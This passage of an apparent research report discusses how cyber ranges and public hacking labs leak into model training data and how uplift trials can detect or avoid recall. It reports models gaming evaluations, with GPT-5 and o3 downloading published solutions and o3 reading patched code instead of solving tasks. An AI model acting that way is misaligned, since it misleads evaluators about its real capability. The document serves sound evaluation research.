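Dozens of people may see a range during an uplift trial, many of them from a community that enjoys writing up solutions. Wainright found live solutions to Hack The Box challenges even though the site's rules forbid publishing them. A private range has no leaderboard or badge, so participants have less reason to show off, but people still like to talk about an interesting puzzle.

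Researchers usually have participants sign a confidentiality agreement, which probably deters most people from leaking details. They can also limit what participants are able to pass on by providing the computers, blocking copying and screenshots, and never revealing the full solution, even to people who got stuck. But a participant can still describe the route from memory, perhaps anonymously, and a legal penalty comes only after the text is online.

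Participants can leak details of the range to each other within the same trial. If they take part in different weeks, someone from the first week can tell someone in the last where to look. Such tips can reach either arm, but if control participants get them, they will do better than they would have alone, and the trial will underestimate the uplift. Testing everyone at the same time prevents this but requires a separate copy of the range for each participant.

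#### Text sent to a model provider

Participants in the AI arm can't avoid exposing the range, since they have to describe what they see to get help. They paste in lists of users, scan results, error messages and sometimes passwords. By the end of a successful session, the conversation amounts to a walkthrough of the range, which will be in the next model's training data if the provider keeps the conversation and trains on it.

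DSIT uses its contracts to try to prevent leaks while a range is being built. Suppliers must hand over the solutions to AISI, and the task details "should not be tested on any model with logging". A developer therefore can't check whether a half-finished task is too easy by trying it on an ordinary chatbot that keeps records. The clause can't give the same protection in a trial that uses a provider's model, because the provider's computers have to process the text.

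For the trial itself, researchers can ask the provider for a no-retention agreement, under which it deletes the conversations and doesn't train on them. The agreement has to cover the accounts that participants use, and it won't help if someone opens a personal chatbot account on their phone. It also has to cover conversations that the provider's safety systems flag. AISI lists monitoring among the measures that developers of closed models can use against misuse, and a novice asking for help to break into a company network looks like misuse. If the provider is allowed to keep flagged conversations, that exception could apply to most of the AI arm. Web search creates another gap, because a query that contains a machine's name also goes to the search company.

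Providers can change their published policies, so researchers should get the terms for the trial in writing. Even then, they usually couldn't confirm that the provider had deleted anything.

A team can close this route completely by running an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on its own hardware. AISI notes that such a model can run without returning any data to the provider. But in AISI's tests, the best open models were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability, so a trial with an open model would probably underestimate what an attacker could get from the best closed one. Some teams might accept this, particularly if they are interested in attackers who want to avoid a provider's monitoring.

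#### Vendors

A company that builds a range for one customer can sell something similar to another. SpecterOps calls its attack paths the "greatest hits" of its work for clients, and says that both AI developers and government evaluators trust its ranges. There's no evidence that it has resold AISI's design. But when developers and evaluators buy from the same supplier, a government could end up testing a model on a scenario much like one that the developer had bought for practice.

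A developer that owned a copy of a scenario could train an agent on it thousands of times, which would be worse than a stray forum post about it. The developer might do this in good faith, without knowing that an evaluator used the same design.

A buyer can insist on owning the code and forbid resale. DSIT's published summaries contain no such term, although the full contracts may. But a contract can't easily control the designers' experience. They will build the next customer's range too, and they may well reuse a clever trick, a naming habit or a favourite order of attack without copying any code.

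#### Screenshots and examples in papers

Researchers can also leak a range when they publish their results. Readers want to see what happened, and one screenshot of a transcript might show a machine's name, a user and a password. Publishing the transcript as an image offers little protection, because models can read text in images. CAISI's report on cheating includes several transcript excerpts, including one that shows how GPT-4o bypassed a task in the internal version of CVE-Bench.

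Before publication, someone who knows the solution can check every figure and replace the names with placeholders. The team can also hold back detailed examples until it has stopped using the range. These steps work fairly well for any single paper. They work less well when details accumulate across sources, as when one paper names the milestones, another describes the software and a conference talk mentions a trick needed partway through the solution. Removing more detail also makes it harder for outsiders to check the team's conclusions.

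#### Repeated use across model generations

Evaluators reuse private ranges, as they do public labs, to compare new models with old ones. AISI's report on Mythos Preview shows results on The Last Ones for nine models, going back to GPT-4o, from more than 100 runs. Some runs used as many as 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models process. AISI later added GPT-5.5 and two open models. It may have agreements that keep data from these runs out of training, but each run on a provider's service is another chance for those agreements to fail.

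A leak of this kind would be hard to detect from the scores. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete. If the ranges were still private, the improvement came from skill and, because ten attempts is a small number, some luck, but some of it could be memory if records of earlier runs had reached the newer version's training data. AISI reports no sign that this happened.

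The amount of exposure matters too. GOAD's solution is on the web in many copies, written up by several people, while the solution to a private range that evaluators have used for a year might be recorded only in some logs on a provider's servers. Even if a few of those logs got into a training set, the model would have far less opportunity to memorize the solution. A lightly used private range is probably still much better protected than any public lab.

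Repeated use can also leave clues inside the range. CAISI found that agents had taken the solution to one public challenge from a configuration file that its own set-up had accidentally left accessible. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) saw one model use progress that another had left behind. These leaks are the easiest to fix because the team controls the machines and can search them for stray flags and rebuild them after every attempt.

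Evaluators can slow the wider leakage by rotating between several ranges. To compare models fairly, they then need ranges of equal difficulty, because otherwise a difference in results may come from the networks rather than the models. To check that two ranges are equally hard, they need people or models to attack both, which costs money and exposes the ranges further. Uplift trials have an advantage because both arms face the same network at the same time. A team can therefore use a new range for each trial without biasing its estimate of the uplift, although this makes it harder to tell whether uplift has grown since the last trial.

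The last resort is to retire a range after a fixed number of uses. This is expensive and doesn't prevent earlier leaks. Evaluators may have to retire ranges sooner anyway as models improve. Mythos Preview has completed both of AISI's ranges, and AISI expects that ranges without defences will soon be too easy to distinguish between the most capable models. It plans to build new ones with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Some evaluators have also begun to use targets with no known solution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for example, uses real software and hardware without planted vulnerabilities. When the task is to find a new flaw in such a system, there is no solution to leak until somebody finds one.

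## The case for altered labs and newly released targets

Most uplift trials only need a target that stays unknown until the trial is over. The developer must have finished collecting the model's training data before anyone published the solution, and the participants must never have attacked the target. Neither condition requires secrecy after the trial, so a team can alter a public lab, or pick one that is newer than the model, run the trial, and then publish the whole network with the results. This should cost less than a private range, and readers can see exactly what participants attacked.

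Publication also makes a target unsuitable for later trials, because the next generation of models may train on it. A team that wants to repeat the trial in a year will need another target, so the approach only works if new targets are fairly easy to make.

### Five ways to alter a lab

Saltmarsh, a public lab invented for this example, imitates a small company with a web server, a file server, a database server and a domain controller. In its walkthrough, the intruder finds the password of a clerk called Osric in a text file on the file server's shared drive. Somebody has mistakenly given Osric's account control of the database server. On that server the intruder finds login details that a domain administrator left behind, and uses them to take over the domain controller. A participant using a model that has memorized the walkthrough can learn from it where to look at each step, and can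 get Osric's password before finding the file.

The team can change Saltmarsh in stages, each of which adds to the earlier changes and makes more of the walkthrough useless.

1. Change the names and addresses. Osric becomes Petra, and every machine gets a new name. The model can no longer tell the participant which user or address to look for, and it may not recognize the lab at all. But Osric's old password still opens Petra's account, so a participant who tries it on every user will get in. The route survives too, and it is easy to follow because the network still has only one file server and one database server.
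2. Change the passwords. The participant now has to find the text file before logging in as Petra. A model that recalls the walkthrough can still point to the file server's shared drive.
3. Move the weaknesses to other machines. The text file goes on the web server. Petra's account now controls the file server, which is also where the administrator left the login details. The recalled locations are wrong, but the participant can still benefit from knowing what to look for at each stage: a password in a file, then an account with too many rights, then some forgotten login details.
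4. Change the order of the chain. The intruder now begins with login details that an ordinary user left on the web server. They open an account with too many rights, which leads to a text file containing the domain administrator's password. The recalled sequence no longer works. The model may still suggest the same three kinds of weakness, and that narrows the search.
5. Add new software. The team writes an ordering program for the company, with a flaw that the intruder has to exploit to get past the web server. Nobody has published an analysis of this program, so the model has nothing to recall about that step. It can still recall whatever the team left unchanged. It can also use general knowledge of similar programs, which the trial should count.

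A team that completes this list will have built something close to a private range and done much of the design work one requires, so most teams will want to stop earlier.

Renaming is the easiest change, but an old name can remain in an account description, a login script or a scheduled task, and a single leftover may be enough for a model to recognize the lab. Software can rename things more consistently than a person. DreadGOAD, an extended version of GOAD, can generate copies of the lab with random names in place of the *Game of Thrones* ones. Its documentation calls the copies "graph-isomorphic", which means that only the labels differ and the network keeps the same shape and attack paths.

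A copy that keeps every attack path working should be about as hard as the original, and the team can compare its results with earlier ones from GOAD. Larger changes reduce recall more, but they make the difficulty harder to predict.

### Networks that software assembles

Moving weaknesses around by hand is slow, because each step of an attack depends on the one before. If the text file in Saltmarsh ends up on a machine that the intruder can't yet reach, the lab has no solution. In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when software combines weaknesses blindly. They used a library of known software flaws to generate 200 networks, each with three vulnerable machines in a row. All the machines started properly in 177 of the networks, but an AI agent with instructions for exploiting every flaw could complete the attack on only eight.

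Jiang and colleagues then had their software check that each flaw gives the intruder what the next one requires. For example, an intruder who can only read files on one machine can't use an attack that requires running commands from it. The software also checked for practical obstacles it could detect in advance, such as network rules that would block the attack. With both checks, the agent completed 120 of 200 networks.

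So a team that rearranges a lab has to attack it from beginning to end before the trial. Confirming that the machines are running isn't enough, since 190 of the 200 carefully assembled networks passed that test. Even a complete attack only proves that one route exists. Jiang and colleagues say they don't rule out others, and an unplanned shortcut would spoil a trial that counts steps along the intended route.

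The full collection began with 1,840 candidate networks, of which 1,148 (62.4%) passed the test attack. Those that passed contain 287 different attack chains, each set in four sizes of network. Assembling a candidate and attacking it for the first time took about 16 minutes on average. Building labs this way costs far less than a government contract worth nearly £1 million, but Jiang and colleagues' chains are short and linear, and the team did not have to supply human baselines.

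The parts of these networks aren't new, either. Jiang and colleagues drew on public collections of flaws that became known between 2010 and 2026, so a model may have read about every flaw in a chain without having seen the chain itself. This is mostly acceptable in an uplift trial, as is other general knowledge of software flaws.

It is less clear that such networks resemble those an attacker would meet. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) treats this as an open problem for automatic generators, which may produce environments that are "structurally correct but substantively limited". Jiang and colleagues audited 150 of their networks and found that the flaws behaved as they originally did in 146. That is good evidence that the flaws are genuine, but it doesn't address Ghanem's complaint that generated ranges are incoherent.

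*RangeFactory* also provides some evidence about which facts are worth changing. Jiang and colleagues gave four AI models different amounts of information about the same networks. With only the entry point and the goal, the strongest model, Kimi-K3, completed 15.4% of them. A map of the network raised this to 20.1%. When the researchers also told it which services to attack, which known flaws they had and which logins it would need, it completed 55.7%. For the other three models, the map added 2 to 4 percentage points and the remaining details added 17 to 26.

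If recalled facts help in the same way as facts that researchers supply, knowing the password and which machine is weak matters far more than knowing the layout. Changing passwords and moving weaknesses would then be more useful than redrawing the network. This would not hold for every lab, because a map of three machines in a row contains little information, while a map of a large company's network might save an intruder days. The researchers also point out that naming a public flaw lets a model use whatever it has already read about it.

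### Harder or easier than the original

Altering a lab may change performance for reasons unrelated to memory. Jiang and colleagues showed this by adding ordinary machines to their networks while keeping the attack chain the same. As the number of visible machines rose from about 7 to about 50, the models' success rates fell by roughly 10 percentage points and their attempts took 71 to 84% longer. A team that adds a few decoys to GOAD to make it look unfamiliar should expect a similar effect.

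Even moving a lab to a different host can change which attacks work. *NodeZero vs. GOAD* (Sunkavally, 2025) describes Horizon3's copy of the GOAD lab as "a little harder than the vanilla version". The copy had security updates that ruled out attacks on known software flaws. It also ran on Amazon's cloud, where some of the older network protocols that attackers can exploit in GOAD don't work.

The most systematic test of altered challenges used single programs rather than networks. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) took 16 public hacking challenges written in Python and produced 23 altered versions of each. Some versions renamed everything in the code. Others added useless loops, conditions, functions or comments, or a combination of these. In the most drastic versions, a separate tool scrambled and compressed the whole program. None of the changes affected what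 the program did, so the original attack still worked. The researchers ran 13 configurations of AI models on every version, five times each.

| Version of the challenge | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names only | 97.3% |
| Combination of useless code and comments | 64.0% |
| The same combination with new names | 55.7% |
| Scrambled code, with or without other changes | 22.9% to 28.8% |

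Judging by the logs, the fall from 98% to 56% happened because the altered challenges took more work, not because memorized solutions had been removed. In 97.9% of the failures the model reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, and in only 1.1% did it submit three wrong flags. On the versions with combined changes and the original names, the models used nearly twice as many tools as on the originals, mostly to search for the important lines among the useless ones.

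The renaming result is harder to interpret, because the models may have solved the challenges by reading the code, or they might equally have remembered the method, which renaming doesn't change. Honarvar and colleagues deliberately chose challenges that good models could already solve, and a model that can see the entire program has little use for memory. In a company network, the weak account is hidden among many others, so remembering its name could save much more time.

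Results on the scrambled versions suggest that few of the models were submitting memorized flags. The changes preserved each program's behaviour, so the flag presumably stayed the same, and a model that had memorized it could have submitted it without reading any code. Three of the 16 challenges were trivial in every version because the model only had to run the program. If the models solved nearly all of those three, their success rate on the other 13 scrambled challenges was only around one in ten.

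Both arms of an uplift trial face the same altered lab, so extra difficulty doesn't favour either arm, but it can change the size of the uplift. In the earlier example, 14 of 40 people succeeded in the AI arm and 6 of 40 in the control arm, an uplift of 20 percentage points. On a harder version, the numbers might be 4 and 2, and the uplift would fall to 5 points even if the model had never remembered anything. A team can test people with and without AI on both versions to see how much harder the altered lab is for the control arm.

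Alterations can also make a lab easier. If the team gives Petra rights over a new machine and forgets that an administrator is always logged in there, participants can skip half the chain. Cleaning up old names may remove false leads that wasted people's time. Before the trial, a few testers who don't know either version should attack both without AI, and the team should compare their times and routes.

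### When the model remembers the wrong lab

Recall can also hinder participants. Suppose the team moves the weaknesses in Saltmarsh to other machines but keeps the old names. The model, recalling the original lab, directs the participant to the file server for Osric's password, then suggests increasingly thorough searches of a shared drive that no longer contains it. Trying the old password could set the participant back further if the network locks accounts after a few failed logins.

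A novice may be slow to notice. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed a competition in which participants typically ran commands or code that the AI suggested and reported the output within 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of these suggestions after looking at them. Most had said beforehand that they preferred to understand what they were running.

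An attacker who used the same model on a real company would rarely have this problem, because the model would have no old walkthrough to confuse with the company's network. The trial would therefore understate the model's usefulness. In a half-altered lab, recall might help at one step and mislead at the next, so the team couldn't tell whether its result was too high or too low.

How often this happens is unknown. Honarvar and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle it, because the original method still worked and a model that remembered it would have been right. The danger is probably greatest when a lab is still easy to recognize but the route through it has changed. A team that plans to move weaknesses should therefore change the names as well, and can tell participants that the network doesn't match any public lab. If a model still recommends a step that makes sense only in the original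 lab, the transcript will at least contain good evidence of recall.

### Labs that are newer than the model

A team can avoid false memories altogether by using a lab that didn't exist when the model's developer collected its data. The GOAD project has produced another lab, DRACARYS, which might suit a trial better than the original. Mayfly wrote DRACARYS as a challenge, not to pack in as many weaknesses as possible, according to Ludus' installation guide, *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)*. The attacker starts from a Linux machine without a user account and has to take control of the domain.

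The same guide repeats his request that players not cheat by looking at "the passwords and flags in the recipe files". As with GOAD, the files that build the lab contain the answers, so the team should compare the model's training data with the code's release date, not the date of the first walkthrough. Participants could also read the files unless the researchers host the lab and block access to the code.

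Timing is the main practical difficulty. A trial with dozens of people takes months to plan, and by then the team may want to switch to a newer model whose training data includes the target. Developers don't always disclose exactly when their data ends, and some update a model without changing its name. It's safer to choose the model and the target together and agree with the provider that neither will change. Even then, a model with web access could look up a solution once somebody posts one.

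A new lab may also share its author with an earlier one. Mayfly wrote both GOAD and DRACARYS, so a model trained on the many walkthroughs of GOAD may have learned which tricks he likes. This would be a small advantage compared with knowing the route through the lab, but it wouldn't help against a company's network.

### Live competitions

Hacking competitions can give a trial new targets and many participants at once, because organizers usually write new challenges for each event. Most of these challenges are separate puzzles, so competitions are less useful for studying attacks on whole networks.

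Hack The Box ran the largest comparison of this kind, NeuroGrid, from 20 to 23 November 2025. Teams had 72 hours to attempt 36 challenges in nine fields, from cryptography-style puzzles to secure coding, at four levels of difficulty. Some teams supervised AI agents and others worked without AI. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 AI teams attempted at least one challenge. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

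Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human-only teams. The company divided the AI teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human-only teams' rate, then averaged the ratios. This method gives a lot of weight to challenges that hardly any teams solved. For example, if 50% of AI teams and 40% of human-only teams solve an easy challenge, and 5% and 1% solve a hard one, the ratios are 1.25 and 5. Their average is about 3.1, although the AI teams' overall solve rate is only about a third higher. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box gives average solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of 1.7.

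The advantage shrank among better teams, from 3.2 times overall to 2.3 in the top 10% and 1.69 in the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges and the best AI team solved 32. These results are weak evidence that AI adds little for experts, because the best of 958 human-only teams will usually beat the best of 120 AI teams even if the two groups are equally good, and the top 5% of the AI teams is only six teams.

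Hack The Box says that AI teams were 43% faster among all teams that solved a challenge, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average. Hack The Box used median times for each challenge and warns readers not to judge speed from aggregate totals, so the two figures may have been calculated differently. Both include only teams that succeeded, so if AI helps weaker teams slowly solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, the AI group will look slower.

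The bigger problem is that teams chose whether to use AI rather than being assigned at random, though Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid a "controlled comparison". Teams that brought an AI agent may have been more skilled, more motivated or better funded than the others, and any of these could raise their solve rate. The company's report also doesn't describe any check that human-only teams avoided chatbots, or explain how the organizers made sure the challenges were new. NeuroGrid therefore can't show how much of the AI teams' better performance came from AI.

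Hack The Box has an interest in the answer too, since it sells training for people and AI agents, and its report advises security chiefs to spend more on AI-assisted training. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the company did publish results that favour human teams. But a buyer would want an independent analysis of the data before redesigning a workforce around the figures.

Tang and colleagues studied a much smaller event but had much better information about it. They held a 24-hour competition on a university campus with 17 challenges that they had commissioned for it and never released. Of the 95 competitors, 41 joined the study and received an AI assistant with access to Claude models. The researchers recorded 2,299 messages, surveyed the participants before and after, and checked who had captured which flag.

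Participants most often asked the assistant to solve a whole challenge, even though most had expected to work by trial and error. People who reported more experience with AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was clear, compared with 27% for those with little experience. One participant with no background in hacking solved several challenges after asking the assistant a series of questions, and said afterwards that they couldn't have done it alone.

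The study had no control arm, so this result can't establish uplift. The 54 competitors who didn't join can't serve as a control group, because they selected themselves and Tang and colleagues describe no rule that kept them from using other AI tools. The link between AI experience and success may also partly reflect practice at hacking, because the researchers measured experience by the number of security challenges a person had already solved with AI.

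The new challenges are more informative about the AI systems that Tang and colleagues ran without human partners. The strongest system solved 12 of the 17 and scored 4,900 points, enough for second place among the human teams, for less than $100 in model fees. It had up to three attempts at each challenge, and the researchers added up its running time instead of making it compete against the clock. Still, it had no published solutions to memorize, so this is good evidence that current systems can solve university-level challenges by skill. Tang and colleagues plan to release the challenges after publication, which will let other researchers inspect them and developers train on them.

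An organizer could turn such an event into an uplift trial by randomly assigning volunteers to work with or without an AI assistant. People who came to win might object to being assigned to work without one. It would be fairer to let each team use AI on its own randomly chosen half of the challenges. Supervisors would have to enforce the rule, which is easier in person than online.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* used old challenges instead. The student, one of the paper's two authors, attacked a reconstruction of five challenges from the previous year's Austrian national competition and solved four with AI. 29 people who had tried the originals reported from memory how long they had taken and how many approaches they had attempted, though as few as four of them answered for some challenges. The student was faster than their average on two of the solved challenges and slower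 on the other two. One of the slower ones took her seven hours and 19 attempts, while their average was under two hours and about four attempts.

Because the competition was over, solutions could have reached the web before the student began. Nineteen attempts at a beginner's challenge suggest that the model didn't remember the answer, but a fast result would have been hard to interpret. The student also had about six years of experience running computer systems, and the comparison group consisted of people who chose to answer a survey.

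## Whether models recall public labs or look up the answers

Altered labs and private ranges are worth using only if models would otherwise benefit from what the web contains about public labs. Happe and Cito searched the logs of their GOAD experiment for signs that models were recalling the lab and found none. CAISI reviewed its own tests and found that models had downloaded published solutions. Both results are narrower than they first appear, and the models involved are now more than a year old.

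### The GOAD experiment

Happe and Cito's system, Cochise, divides the work between two models. The planner, OpenAI's o1, keeps a to-do list for the whole attack, adds each new finding to it and chooses the next task. The executor, GPT-4o, turns that task into commands, runs them on a Linux machine inside the network and reads the output. It gets up to ten rounds per task, then reports to the planner and starts the next task with no memory of the last one. The planner has to pass on any password or account name the executor will need, so a reader of the logs can usually trace where each one came from.

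The first version of the paper reports six runs of two hours each. Happe and Cito stopped at six because two runs in a row had produced no new accounts and no new leads. They counted an account as captured only if the system recovered its password or logged in with a stolen ticket or hash (a scrambled form of the password). The system captured one to three accounts per run, and five different accounts across all six. It ended each run with an average of 6.5 promising leads that it had noted but not followed up.

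Happe and Cito published a longer, peer-reviewed version in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* in August 2025. It compares five model configurations, some with reasoning models and some without, and includes open-weight models.

Happe and Cito expected a model with GOAD's solution in its training data to take shortcuts, such as logging in with one of the lab's well-known passwords before doing anything to obtain it. Such a step is non-causal because it relies on information the attacker has not yet found in the target. To find non-causal steps, a reviewer checks the log for the source of the password used in each login. The step is causal if the system had earlier read the password in a file or cracked it from a hash. If the password has no source, the model guessed or remembered it. Happe and Cito found no non-causal steps in the first version's logs.

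Other details in the logs are also decent evidence that o1 and GPT-4o weren't reciting a walkthrough. On average, 36% of the system's commands were invalid, and one password-cracking tool failed in 94% of its 34 uses because the model gave it malformed input. In one run, the system captured a user's hash, couldn't load it into either of its cracking tools, captured it again in a usable format and then recovered the password. A model that remembered the password could have skipped those steps. The system also compromised only five of about 30 accounts in twelve hours of attacks, which is few for a system that had the answers.

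### What the check could miss

The check would not catch a model that remembered where to look. If the model went straight to the right server, found a password there and logged in, every step in the log would have a proper source. These locations are easy to learn from the web. *Game Of Active Directory v2*, the announcement of the lab's second version by Mayfly (mayfly277), names the machines that run the lab's databases and web server.

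A remembered password can also look like a lucky guess. Happe and Cito told the models not to run long guessing attacks against live logins, but the planner still proposed trying a few common passwords on a few accounts. The models also invented passwords to fit the *Game of Thrones* theme. If a recalled password resembled one of these guesses, a reviewer would have no good way to tell the two apart.

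The set-up removed some of the best opportunities to detect recall. Happe and Cito put a list of likely usernames, modelled on one in a GOAD walkthrough, on the attack machine to stand in for the research a real intruder would do on a company's staff. They also stored a backup list of the servers' names and addresses, as professional testers typically do. These choices are reasonable for an experiment about hacking skill. But using a username or server name before finding it would have shown that a model remembered the lab, and here the model could have read both on its own machine. The username list also gave the models a small part of the published solution, regardless of what they remembered.

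Reviewers could check only the models' written output. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, so the logs record which task the planner chose but may not record why.

Even for the kind of recall that the check can catch, the first version's result from six runs rules out frequent shortcuts much better than occasional ones. If a third of all runs contained a non-causal step, the chance of seeing none in six runs would still be about 9% (two thirds to the power of six).

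The models' age is probably the most serious limitation. The first version used a GPT-4o release from August 2024 and an o1 release from December 2024, and the journal version can't include anything later than mid-2025. Newer models have had more GOAD write-ups to train on, and larger models tend to memorize more of their training data, so a clean result for o1 is weak evidence about a model released in 2026.

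### Newer models on GOAD

Newer models do better on the lab. A post on netidee, the site of an Austrian fund for internet projects, reports that in spring 2026 a recent version of Cochise with Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview reliably took control of one or two of GOAD's three domains for less than two euros. The runs in the first version of the paper cost $23 on average and captured only individual accounts. Models have also improved a lot on AISI's private ranges, so skill probably explains most of the change. Memory could still explain some of it, and researchers would need to check the logs of the new runs to find out.

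dos Santos's study of October 2026 covers the most recent models, including GPT-6 Astra. His tool, NeuroSploit, surrounds a model with written playbooks, safety rules and a step in which other models vote on its findings. With the tool, nine models confirmed 96 to 100% of the 14 classes of weakness that he lists for GOAD, and took over all three domains in 118 to 182 minutes. Three of the models, all versions of Claude Opus, also attacked the lab without the tool and confirmed 21 to 54%. He concludes that the tool matters more than the choice of model.

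dos Santos did not test for contamination, and he doesn't mention it among the study's limitations. His prompt for the runs without the tool told the models that they were attacking GOAD and described the network's layout. It is hard to think of a stronger cue for a model that has read the walkthroughs.

The models did poorly in those runs even with the lab's name in front of them, and they never tried to attack across the trust between the two forests. mayfly277 added the second forest so that people could practise that kind of attack, and a model with ready access to GOAD's solution would presumably have tried it. However, dos Santos's measure rewards breadth, so a model might remember one route in detail and still score badly.

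He does use training data to explain failure, since he thinks the models neglected some attacks because less has been written about them than about the famous ones. This is plausible, but he didn't measure it. If training data can explain those misses, it might also explain the attacks the models found.

The study may contain better evidence about whether models recall the lab than it reports. In the runs without the tool, dos Santos counted 39 errors in which a model invented or embellished a command's output. In 14 of them, the model described what the command would show without running it. Someone could compare the invented usernames, passwords and permissions with GOAD's configuration files. If they matched facts that the model had not yet found and nobody could have guessed, the model was recalling the lab.

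The playbooks could also supply the answers. NeuroSploit has 22 for individual Active Directory attacks and seven for longer chains, and together they cover the same classes of weakness as the lab. If dos Santos refined them while practising on GOAD, every model would benefit from what he learned there, even one whose training data didn't mention the lab. The same problem arises when a vendor tunes its product on a public lab before a timed run.

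The study's figures deserve little weight in any case. It is one author's test of his own tool, and its description of the lab doesn't match GOAD very well:

- dos Santos labels the first domain controller "Winterfell". In GOAD that machine is called Kingslanding, and Winterfell is the second controller, as it is in Happe and Cito's logs.
- He gives the lab's version as v2 in one place and 5.1.2 in another, while Orange Cyberdefense's page for the project has the heading "GOAD (v3)".
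- He describes five machines with Windows Server 2019. Happe and Cito's copy had a mixture of the 2016 and 2019 editions.
- His method section gives three runs per model without the tool, but his analysis of failures gives nine.

Any one of these could be a mistake or a deliberate change to the lab, but together they make it hard to be sure which network the models attacked. Without knowing that, readers can't compare the results with anyone else's.

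### Models that look up answers

The evidence that models sometimes look up solutions is firmer. In November 2025 CAISI published a review of logs it had already collected for other purposes. It built an AI-based tool to search the logs for cheating, and staff confirmed each successful case by hand. One set of logs came from Cybench, a benchmark of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, many of which have write-ups online. In three instances GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding its solution on the web, and o3 did so once. The tool found no such case for the other models, which included Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's R1.

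The models downloaded web pages with ordinary command-line tools, so they didn't need a search feature. In the transcript that CAISI shows, GPT-5 then searched a write-up for text in the format of a flag. Switching off a chatbot's search button therefore doesn't prevent lookup if the model can run commands on a machine with internet access. On a second benchmark, made up of real software bugs, CAISI had left the internet on so that models could install the packages they needed. Twice, o3 used the connection to read a later version of the code in which the bug had already been fixed.

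Blocking the web would not have prevented the leak from CAISI's own configuration file, which contained a Cybench solution.

Models rarely looked up answers in these logs. CAISI lists 11 models in its Cybench results, and each attempted all 40 challenges at least once. That makes at least 440 attempts, so the four cases are less than 1% of the total. CAISI warns that its tool may have missed some cases.

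The average is not very reassuring for an uplift trial, though, because a trial usually has one target. If that target is GOAD, the model can search for a distinctive name and find several complete guides. The two models that succeeded were also among the most capable that CAISI tested, and GPT-5 succeeded more often than its predecessor o3. A trial in late 2026 would use a stronger model than either.

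In the same logs, every model tried to guess the flag of at least one Cybench challenge without solving it, and some did this in most of their attempts. None of the guesses was right. A model that had memorized a flag could have submitted it then, so the models probably couldn't recall these flags.

The models may still have remembered the rest of the solution. A write-up may give the flag only once, and flags often contain arbitrary characters, whereas the author explains the method at length and other authors explain it again in their own words. Also, the guesses that CAISI counted were assembled by the models from words and clues in the challenge's description. A model that did some plausible work and then submitted a flag from memory might appear to have solved the challenge.

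CAISI's review covers only lookup, and the successful lookups are weak evidence of what a model remembers. A model that searches for a flag presumably doesn't know it, but it may well remember that a write-up exists or roughly how the challenge works.

### Other ways to detect recall

A more direct approach is to test the model on the lab's details without giving it access to the lab or the web. Researchers could write 20 four-option multiple-choice questions from GOAD's configuration files. A model that guessed every answer would get about five right, and its chance of getting 12 or more would be less than 1 in 1,000.

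Because of the lab's theme, anyone who has read the novels could guess that a server called Winterfell belongs to a domain called "north". Questions about arbitrary facts, such as which of several similar accounts controls a particular server, would be a better test of recall.

A high score on such a test is good evidence that the model has read about the lab, but it doesn't establish that the model would use what it knows during an attack. A low score is harder to interpret. The model might refuse to answer because the questions look like preparation for an attack, or it might recall the solution only when it sees familiar output from the network.

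Researchers can also compare a model's results on targets that appeared before and after its training data ends, as *PentestEval* did for individual software flaws. With whole labs, the difficulty is that an old lab and a new one are rarely equally hard. An older model that has read about neither lab can help to correct for this:

Recall effect = (newer model on old lab − newer model on new lab) − (older model on old lab − older model on new lab)

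Suppose the newer model completes 70% of the steps on the old lab and 50% on the new one, while the older model completes 35% and 30%. The newer model's score is 20 percentage points higher on the old lab and the older model's is 5 points higher, so the estimated recall effect is 15 points. This assumes that the newer model's extra skill would help it equally on both labs, which nobody can check directly.

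The method is nearly useless for GOAD because the project's code has been public since 2021. A language model that had finished training by then would be too weak to score much above zero on either lab, so its scores couldn't show which lab was harder.

Testing models on altered copies of public labs avoids the need for an older model. In *Good News for Script Kiddies?*, Jin, Fu and Li (2025) rewrote five software security labs to reduce bias from training data, then tested whether models could write attacks for them. To measure recall as well as limit it, researchers also have to run the same model on the original labs and compare the results. This comparison will overstate recall if the changes make a lab harder, and understate it if the original solution still works.

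Researchers can use statistical tests to look for evidence that a model has trained on a text. A language model assigns a probability to each successive piece of text, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to passages it has trained on. For a lab, researchers could take a list whose order is arbitrary, such as the user accounts in a configuration file, and calculate the probability that the model gives to the list in its published order and in each of 999 random orders. If *k* of the random orders score at least as high as the published one, the chance of the published order ranking this high with a model that has never seen the file is (*k* + 1)/1,000.

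This test works only if the order is arbitrary. If the file lists all the members of one fictional family together, a model might assign that order a higher probability because it makes sense. The test also requires the probabilities that the model assigns to a text the researchers choose, which developers of closed models generally don't provide. A positive result would establish only that the model was trained on the file or a copy of it, and the model might have memorized very little of use to an attacker.

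A negative result from any of these methods means little until someone has shown that the method can catch a model known to have memorized the lab. Researchers could make such a model fairly cheaply by training a copy of an open-weight model on GOAD's walkthroughs. They would train a second copy on the same amount of text about other labs, so that both learned hacking techniques but only the first learned GOAD. Reviewers who didn't know which copy was which could then look for non-causal steps in the logs of both. If they couldn't identify the copy trained on the walkthroughs, Happe and Cito's clean result would be much less reassuring.

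### An experiment that would settle the question

The best test would combine these trained copies with four versions of GOAD. Two would keep the lab's published names and passwords, and two would have new ones. In each pair, one version would leave the weaknesses where the walkthroughs describe them, and the other would move them.

| | Weaknesses in their published places | Weaknesses moved |
|---|---|---|
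| Published names and passwords | Anything the model remembers can help | Passwords can help, but remembered places mislead |
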